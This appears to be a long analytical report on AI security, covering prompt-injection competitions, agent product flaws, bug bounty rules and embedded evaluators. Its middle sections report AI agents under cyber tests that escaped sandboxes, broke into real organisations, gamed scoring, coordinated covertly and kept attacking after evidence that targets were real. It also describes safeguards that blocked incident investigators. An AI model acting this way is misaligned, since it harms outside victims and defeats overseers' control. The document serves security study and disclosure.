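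Anthropic's adaptive coding test can also give quite different results from one system card to the next. In September, Shade successfully attacked Opus 5 without safeguards in 27 of the 40 scenarios, up from 13 in July. A better-trained attacker could explain the increase, though Sonnet 5 failed in seven scenarios both times.

Adaptive attackers sometimes fail. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, in which about 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent and equally good, the success rate would be below about 0.05% at 95% confidence. Willison takes this as a sign that developers' training is making attacks much harder, which seems right. He still advises against deploying an assistant where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because someone may find an attack that nobody in the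 challenge tried.

### What participants could not attack

Competitions are very good at finding ways to deceive a model, which is one part of the problem. Hundreds of people with different habits try far more approaches than a small internal team could, and the results cover several companies' models under roughly similar conditions. Dziemian and colleagues also plan quarterly updates, which should keep the attacks from becoming outdated as ART's did.

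Anthropic describes its models' results in the live bounty as a lower bound on the practical robustness of deployed systems, because its products add protections that the bounty left out. This holds for the attacks in the bounty if the protections work, but not for a product as a whole, because a product also adds software that can fail, as it did in CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent.

Participants could not find flaws in a product's software. In the first IPI competition, an attacker controlled one marked place in an email, file or web page and could win only by changing what the model did. A language model simulated some of the tools, others returned prepared answers, and many of the computer-use scenarios ran on simple websites built for the competition. Participants therefore couldn't have found flaws like Claude for Chrome's missing click check or Claude Code's running project settings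 early, and any software bugs they did find would have been in Gray Swan's website.

The agent also had only one turn to respond, so participants in this kind of competition couldn't find anything like the editable rules in Ash's memory. Because the organisers chose the harmful action in advance, a participant who made an agent do something worse would have scored nothing.

EchoLeak began with a planted email of the kind these competitions test, and a good benchmark could estimate how often such emails work. But even a 0% attack success rate on that benchmark could leave in place the other weaknesses EchoLeak used, which were in Copilot's link filter and in Teams.

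## Weaknesses in developers' own test environments and business systems

Gray Swan's contestants attacked agents in environments that the organisers had built, and developers also run many of their own evaluations in artificial environments. In 2026, some of those environments failed, and AI models under test broke into real organisations. In October, a security startup got into Anthropic's business systems through software made by other companies.

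Like product flaws such as EchoLeak, these cases all involved a connection to other software that nobody had tested well enough, but no user-facing product was at fault.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

To measure how well a model can attack software, OpenAI gives it practice targets and turns off the classifiers that normally block such work. OpenAI ran one of these tests, ExploitGym, in sandboxes that should have had no access to the internet or to OpenAI's own systems. Agents could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory had some internet access, so the isolation depended on its security, and it had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about.

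In July 2026, agents taking these tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

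Hugging Face found the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't yet know which model the system used. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run themselves. Developers' figures for refused harmful requests don't show when safeguards hinder a victim's investigation in this way.

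On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

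There had been earlier signs that the test environment was failing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) both describe:

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
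| 27 June | A security tool flagged activity that responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | OpenAI repaired and restricted Artifactory, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |

The break-in at Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. This criticism is fair for the break-in itself, which OpenAI didn't notice for about a week. But the monitoring had twice detected the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, which gave staff good reason to stop the evaluation before the agents harmed anyone outside. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

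The test environment also lacked protections that OpenAI's products have. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, so ChatGPT was probably safer than the test environment in this respect.

### Why Anthropic's cases stayed hidden for months

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations:

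- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

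All three happened in environments from Irregular, a firm that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* disagrees, saying that the sandboxes had internet access to make the tests realistic and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. If the source is right, the connection was deliberate, but Anthropic didn't know about it.

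The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* reports that neither Anthropic nor the targets noticed anything until the week of the disclosure. The public registry's security system had removed Mythos 5's package, but the removal evidently did not lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs in real time, or reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Spot checks of transcripts would probably not have been enough. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six, and would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance. Checking the connection before the first run would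 have been much less work and more reliable.

Even the July review was incomplete, because it relied on a search by AI agents that missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR, and discovered a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

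Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four known cases again is only a small test of how much such a search might miss.

Irregular was also involved in a similar case at OpenAI. Axios reports that OpenAI's models were mistakenly given internet access during a test and broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Anthropic incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. That explains how the models reached the internet and why two developers could have nearly the same accident, but not why some of the models kept going after seeing evidence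 that their targets were real.

### Whether better isolation would be enough

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Security executives took a similar view in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, with Aviv Nahum of Above Security blaming "preventable security mistakes". Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it has since revised its judgment of the models' alignment.

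Anthropic's first account relied on what Claude wrote in its reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. For the later assessment, Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes its models' conduct as biased reasoning and recklessness.

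In July, Anthropic gave the research model's decision to stop as one reason for cautious optimism. That decision also looks less reassuring now, because the model continued its attack in most of the later reruns.

Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had not thought to test its models on a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and no solution within the permitted scope. The faulty environments created those conditions by accident. Anthropic then built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models apparently behave better, but Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply outside a simulation.

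Similar behaviour occurred when the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and switched off their cyber classifiers. It had not told the models to avoid the internet. Axios reports that the institute documented 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions included the fake identities and the pressure on a software maintainer described earlier. The institute treats the 19 as a few connected behaviours rather than independent failures, and it is not yet sure when the models understood that their actions were real. It is now adding network restrictions and real-time monitoring to its tests, so at least one outside evaluator had some of the same gaps as the developers.

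### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 700 agents joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could get their cheating accepted. Many people had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to ExploitGym, but within four hours of making contact they had found a general way to produce the answers themselves. Hiding the answers better would therefore probably not have removed the motive.

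Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle" because agents keep getting better at finding holes. Anthropic's reruns support this view, since they suggest that the models' own tendencies contributed to the harm. But better isolation could still prevent many accidents in the meantime, including those where a developer doesn't know a connection exists.

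The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the scope of their investigation. They could study the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, but could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The public account of the warnings in May and June therefore depends on OpenAI. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published findings.

The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to review. Axios reports that the team relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. The researchers don't believe this agent deceived them, but they can't rule it out.

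METR has more freedom under its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it.

### Anthropic's business systems

In the October case, Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup focused on military uses, was trying to get into Anthropic's internal systems. It said its AI agents had found ways in through vulnerabilities in third-party business software. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

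Anthropic said the researchers had already spent several days trying and failing to breach its own software, so the 12 hours don't represent Cathedral's whole effort. But the comparison also supports Cathedral's main point, because a company can be vulnerable through its suppliers even if its own software withstands days of attack. Testing Claude, or the apps built on it, would not have found this weakness.

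Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. The exposed data included business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Cathedral did not access source code, users' conversations with Claude, or model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

Cathedral's report calls such weaknesses in ordinary business software a "wake-up call for every company in America", while Anthropic stresses how limited the access was. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), like Cathedral's report, treats the intrusion as a sign of weak enterprise security. The two companies' descriptions of what happened are largely compatible, since a human resources system would contain salaries and job offers. The exposure was serious for Anthropic's staff and business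 partners, but there is no public evidence that Cathedral could have gone on to reach the models.

Both sides have an interest in how the intrusion looks. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data.

Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and Anthropic also says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. An outsider can't judge this claim without seeing what Cathedral reported and when.

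According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. That is much faster than in its own evaluations, where intrusions went unnoticed for months. But if the monitoring caught only part of the activity, Anthropic may have needed Cathedral's full account to know what else to close and whom to warn.

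## Who may report a flaw, and which flaws count

Bug bounty rules, like those Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking, set out what an outsider may test, which findings earn money and when the finder may publish. They therefore affect which flaws the public hears about.

### A proposal from 34 authors

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that arrangements for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those for ordinary software. They want researchers to use a standard report form and follow agreed rules. They want developers to run broad disclosure programmes with a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. They also want a shared channel for reporting flaws that affect several companies.

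The form would record the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and which of the developer's policies it violates. The shared channel would be a Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre and Appel write that the center would pass each report to everyone who could help, including model developers, app makers, data providers and government agencies, and would inform the public after a delay.

In an April 2025 talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre said that some people who found AI flaws kept quiet because they didn't know where to report them, some emailed a single company, and some posted on social media so that nobody could beat them to it. People who found traditional security vulnerabilities had legal protection, reporting platforms and rewards, with Google alone paying out $12 million in 2024. Longpre saw almost none of this for other AI flaws, although OpenAI and Anthropic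 had started some early bounties.

Longpre didn't say how many finders keep quiet, and it would be hard to find out. Published cases can't settle the question because their finders did report. But many of those finders, including Aim, Varonis and Wiz, were security companies reporting something close to a traditional vulnerability, for which channels already existed. That is what one would expect if Longpre is right. People from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounty platforms and would gain business from broader programmes, helped write the paper.

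One argument for a shared reporting channel is that the same attack can work on several companies' products. LayerX's BioShocking attack worked on six browser products, and Wiz's GhostApproval worked on six coding assistants. A coordination centre could also have alerted companies whose products the finders never tested, but it couldn't have made them act. Three of the six browser makers never replied to LayerX. CERT/CC already coordinates reports about ordinary software, so a new centre would probably be most useful for flaws such as jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. It would also hold details of many unfixed flaws, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

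### What OpenAI and Anthropic reward

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for AI-specific harms that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Its Security Bug Bounty still handles flaws such as access to data beyond a user's permissions. Staff can move a report between the two programmes, so researchers don't have to classify it correctly.

OpenAI does not list reward amounts in its announcement. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems.

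The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's bug bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code. Anthropic has also merged an older disclosure programme into it.

| | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Anthropic's bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, weaknesses in account integrity | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code |
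| Out of scope | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses with no demonstrable harm | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations, social engineering, dependency hijacking and others |
| Reproducibility | At least 50% of the time for planted instructions | A working proof of concept that Anthropic can reproduce |
| Known payments | Up to $7,500, according to Briefly | $100 for some minor categories |

Both companies exclude jailbreaks from these programmes but have paid for them in others. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological content in ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

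It is less clear whether Anthropic's programme covers indirect prompt injection. The policy doesn't mention it by name, and an injection that leaks data could count either as a security flaw or as an excluded problem with the model's responses. OpenAI's rules are clearer because they list indirect prompt injection first.

### The 50% threshold

OpenAI's reproducibility rule saves its staff a lot of work. If an attack succeeds half the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. A rare failure could take dozens of attempts to confirm.

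However, the rule also excludes attacks that would work for an attacker who keeps trying. Shade succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in only one computer-use scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. At that rate, an attacker who makes nine independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once, and sending nine emails takes almost no effort. CAISI's takeover of ChatGPT agent worked about half the time, so it would barely have qualified.

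As models become more resistant, fewer attacks will work at least 50% of the time, but the less reliable ones could do just as much harm when they succeed. OpenAI may still fix a flaw below that threshold, but the finder has less reason to report it. Longpre and Appel's approach seems better, since a report would state how often the bad output appears, with no minimum rate required. OpenAI could then pay less for rarer failures instead of nothing.

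The rule may also explain why the AI Now Institute's attack on coding agents fell outside OpenAI's disclosure policy, even though the safety bounty covers planted instructions that hijack an agent. Outsiders can't tell whether it does without a published success rate.

For tests involving MCP, the standard that connects agents to outside tools, OpenAI also requires researchers to comply with any third party's terms of service. If a researcher wants to test ChatGPT with another company's service, that company's terms could therefore prohibit a test that OpenAI would allow.

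### How Anthropic's rules affect the public record

Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and pays one bounty for vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. This stops people from splitting one discovery into several claims, but a researcher who shows that a fix was incomplete may earn nothing, because the company can treat the new report as part of the old problem. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it closed Manifold's report about forged clicks in Claude for Chrome.

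Anthropic also tells researchers in the policy that it is working on a broader fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt. It still welcomes new reports of such bypasses but will probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix covers them. The policy does not include the number or severity of these flaws.

One of the $100 awards is for reports that lead Anthropic to document a security risk. Another, which is discretionary, is for vulnerabilities that a third party fixes with Anthropic coordinating the repair. A researcher who spends weeks on a link between Claude and another company's software might therefore earn only $100 if the fault is in the other company's software. Anthropic also treats products in preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably lowers the reward when a new feature has had the least outside testing.

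The exclusion of dependency hijacking probably covers Pandex's method of registering unclaimed package names. Similar exclusions are common, since a developer can't vet every package on the internet, but coding agents now choose and install packages themselves.

Anthropic offers a safe harbour, promising not to take legal action against researchers who, in its sole judgement, make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. They must avoid other people's data, do no more than necessary to prove that the flaw exists, and report any data they reach by accident. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days.

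Anthropic's policy bars researchers from telling the public or any third party about a flaw until the company confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for this confirmation, although it refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Anthropic lets them report similar flaws to other affected companies, which helps with attacks like GhostApproval. Longpre and colleagues propose sending flaws to a coordination centre, but researchers would apparently still need Anthropic's consent to send one found in its own systems.

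The protection for people who study jailbreaks is less clear. Anthropic's safe harbour is written for research into vulnerabilities, and the company asks people who study jailbreaks to email a separate address. Longpre and Appel criticise companies that offer only an email address, because email doesn't let researchers report anonymously and track a flaw until it is fixed.

### When a company calls a flaw intended behaviour

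A developer can reject a report even when both sides largely agree on what the product does, as Anthropic did with GhostApproval. Anthropic argued that the user had trusted the project and approved the edit. Wiz argued that the approval meant little because the prompt had named the wrong file.

Anthropic's bounty policy covers a similar situation. If a user lets Claude Code accept edits automatically, it can change any file in the current folder, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user responsible and doesn't count this as a vulnerability. This is reasonable when the user deliberately turned the mode on and knows which folder is open. In Wiz's demonstration, though, the file was outside the folder and the user did get a prompt, so the rule doesn't support Anthropic's rejection, and Wiz has the better argument.

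Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the same weakness in their own products. One company may therefore record a vulnerability where another records normal behaviour, and a company that defines vulnerabilities narrowly will appear to have fewer of them. A company may also change its product after rejecting a report. Wiz says later versions of Claude Code do warn the user.

Such disputes can persist even when an attack has a high success rate. Anthropic gave Johann Rehberger a similar answer about an attack that worked in up to 80% of attempts, well above OpenAI's threshold.

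### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see from the model alone. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

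On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that they have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

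OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research and Transluce describe their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Known terms |
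|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
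| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Critics compared this with a September promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which also offered "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance.

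OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may do so, but the critics are right that it has fallen short of Altman's commitment. Transluce, one of the four assessors, writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has fallen short, but welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors.

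### What the evaluators may publish

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the findings METR publishes about it. But Anthropic can remove non-public information, and the first results show that this makes a difference.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

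A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December to supply the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White conceded that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement even though METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

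The arrangement did allow METR to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The publication of that disagreement is some evidence that Anthropic could not suppress unwelcome findings.

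OpenAI's terms are tighter in some respects. The company can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an OpenAI employee, it needs either a formal statement from the company or independent evidence before publishing it. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can say so.

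Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI granted and which it refused. Like METR in its risk assessments, it takes no payment for the work.

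Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, which security researchers commonly allow. The larger difference is that Aim, with only ordinary access to Copilot, could publish its evidence for EchoLeak, whereas an embedded evaluator sees far more but may have to leave out its best evidence.

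### Product integrations

OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None of the four published assignments mentions connectors, browser extensions or the products that customers build. Apollo might find that a model tries to evade its monitors, and Transluce might find that OpenAI's tests miss deception, but neither has been asked to check where a mailbox connector can send data.

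METR's broader access at Anthropic could in principle extend to products. Its two November reports, however, deal with automated research.

Outsiders who want to test integrations therefore still depend mainly on the bounty programmes. Connectors, the Atlas browser and Codex are among the OpenAI products that researchers may examine for safety problems. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they again plan to focus on OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

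## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The flaws described so far come from many products, and the researchers who found them had very different access. The comparison also includes two more flaws, both made public in July 2026, because they affected platforms that companies use to build their own agents.

### Flaws in two agent-building platforms

OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees describe an agent in ordinary language and connect it to services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. Zenity Labs found that a link to the agent builder could contain instructions, which the builder carried out as soon as a signed-in user opened the link. An attacker could use such a link to create an agent that had access to the victim's connected accounts and kept running on a schedule.

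Zenity Labs named the flaw AgentForger and traced it to two behaviours: the builder treated text in a link as a command from the user, and that command could switch off the approvals meant to restrain the finished agent. Fadilpašić (*Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, 2026) writes that a single phishing link "could have spelled disaster", though the victim also needed access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected service. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after the report.

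Varonis, which also found SearchLeak, discovered a flaw called Rogue Agent in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), attackers could have taken over conversations and tricked customers into giving up sensitive information. The Hacker News (2026) explains that an attacker with one ordinary editing permission could abuse a normal developer feature and the shared environment it ran in, and that the flaw did not involve the model. Google had patched the flaw by the time Axios reported it on 7 July.

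### Fifteen cases side by side

In the table, "tested too gently" means the developer probably ran a relevant test that was less demanding than a determined attack. Developers seldom publish everything they tested, so most entries in the fourth column are inferences. "Existing tests" means published evaluations, not private security checks.

| Case | Where the fault lay | Did published evaluations cover that place? | Likely meaning of "missed" | Would more attempts at existing tests have found it? |
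|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Model, harness (link filter), other software (Teams) | In scope, but no results published | Injection: risk accepted. Leak: tested too gently | Only the injection |
| SearchLeak | Harness (search page, display), other software (Bing) | In scope, but no results published | Never tested | No |
| Takeover of ChatGPT agent | Model and two conventional software flaws | Only the model | Hijacking: risk accepted. Combination: unclear | Only the hijacking |
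| Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome | Harness | No | Known but not fully fixed | No |
| BioShocking | Model | Yes, for two of six products | Tested too gently | Perhaps, with more varied attacks |
| Claude Code's project settings | Harness | No | Never tested | No |
| Plugins that changed after review | Harness | No | Never tested | No |
| AI Now's misleading library | Model and action classifier | Yes | Risk accepted | Probably |
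| GhostApproval | Model and harness (link check, approval box) | Only the model | Disputed | Only the model's part |
| Unregistered packages in llms.txt files | Other companies' websites, and agents that trusted them | No | Never tested | No |
| OpenClaw agents with real accounts | Model and harness | Only the models | Never tested together | Some of the failures |
| Escapes from test environments | Other software, network settings and models | No | OpenAI: warnings underrated. Anthropic: connection never checked | No |
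| Anthropic's business systems | Other software | No | Unclear | No |
| AgentForger | Harness | None known | Never tested | No |
| Rogue Agent | Harness (shared environment for running code) | None known | Unclear | No |

Running the existing tests more times might have fully exposed two of the 15 flaws and partly exposed four, but would not have helped with the other nine. Repetition helps when each attempt has at least a small chance of exposing the flaw. A test that leaves out the faulty component has no chance of doing so, even in 200 attempts.

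None of the 15 faults lay mainly in a connector. Connectors made several of the attacks worthwhile by giving the agent access to something valuable. But the connectors generally worked as intended, so a developer could have tested each one separately and passed them all.

### Integration surfaces

Developers may be overlooking the points where a product exchanges data or commands with other programs and services. Several flaws arose at points that published evaluations did not cover. The forged clicks came from another browser extension, the altered plugins from a marketplace, and Claude Code's hostile settings from a project's files.

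SearchLeak, AgentForger and the forged clicks also share a more specific fault. Software from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted an attacker's command as the user's own before the model received it. The model can't resist this kind of attack because the command reaches it as the user's request.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by component. The messaging channels accounted for 119 of them, and a recurring cause was code that decided whom to trust by a sender name that people can change. A changed display name also fooled Ash in the two-week study, so the model and the ordinary code around it made the same mistake.

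Developers also miss attacks on surfaces they have tested. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tested browser agents, and Anthropic had tested coding agents extensively, but BioShocking and AI Now's misleading library still worked. Microsoft had hired outside testers to look for prompt injection in Copilot before Aim found EchoLeak. OpenAI had a prompt injection test for connectors, which it has since retired. Untested surfaces are still a blind spot, but testing one helps only if the attacks are good and the tester records the right consequences.

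### Realistic data access

Most developer tests use fictional accounts and files, and an agent might behave differently, or do more damage, with real ones. The two-week study of OpenClaw agents is only weak evidence for this, because it had no control group and its most sensitive data was fictional.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares offline replicas of 96 publicly reported incidents, each built in two versions that differ only in whether the hazard blamed for the harm is present. In one incident, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In the hazardous version, the project's software tests used the live database, and in the control they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the hazardous runs and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all the replications, agents built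 on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of hazardous runs and at most 1% of control runs.

The same task was safe without the shared database, so an agent's surroundings matter. But the "live" database was a simulation, so the agent did not need real data to fail. The test designer had to know which hazard to include, and Wang and colleagues knew because the accident had already happened.

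Real systems can contain hazards that a mock environment would leave out because its designer didn't suspect them. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two authorised attacks that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agents. One agent suggested fixes for problems reported on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The testers got into the environment where it ran and found that they could reach copies of other repositories whose owners used the service. The other was a platform for building agents, where files from one session could remain in a later one, possibly for a different user.

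However, most of the 15 cases do not depend on realistic data. Claude Code applied a hostile project's settings whether or not the computer held anything valuable, and a forged click would work just as well on an empty mailbox. Realistic access seems to affect how serious a flaw looks more than whether a tester can find it, so the lack of such access is the least convincing of the three suspected blind spots.

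### Composition with other software

EchoLeak, SearchLeak, the takeover of ChatGPT agent, GhostApproval and AgentForger all did serious harm by combining weaknesses. Suwansathit and colleagues found another example in OpenClaw, where three flaws, each rated moderate or high, together gave an attacker full control of the host computer. Each part of OpenClaw checked trust separately, and no single check covered the whole path.

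Other cases are evidence against composition as a general explanation. The forged clicks and the altered plugins each resulted from one missing check, and BioShocking needed only a misled model in a signed-in browser. EchoLeak's link filter was also faulty on its own.

In most of the chains, fixing any one link would have stopped the attack, so the flaws could have been found without testing the whole product. But judging how much they mattered often required such a test, as with CAISI's two conventional flaws. The way flaws combine therefore better explains why developers underrate weaknesses than why they fail to find them.

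### Larger samples of reported flaws

The 15 cases are well documented but far from a random sample. Larger collections can show whether the model is at fault as often as these cases suggest.

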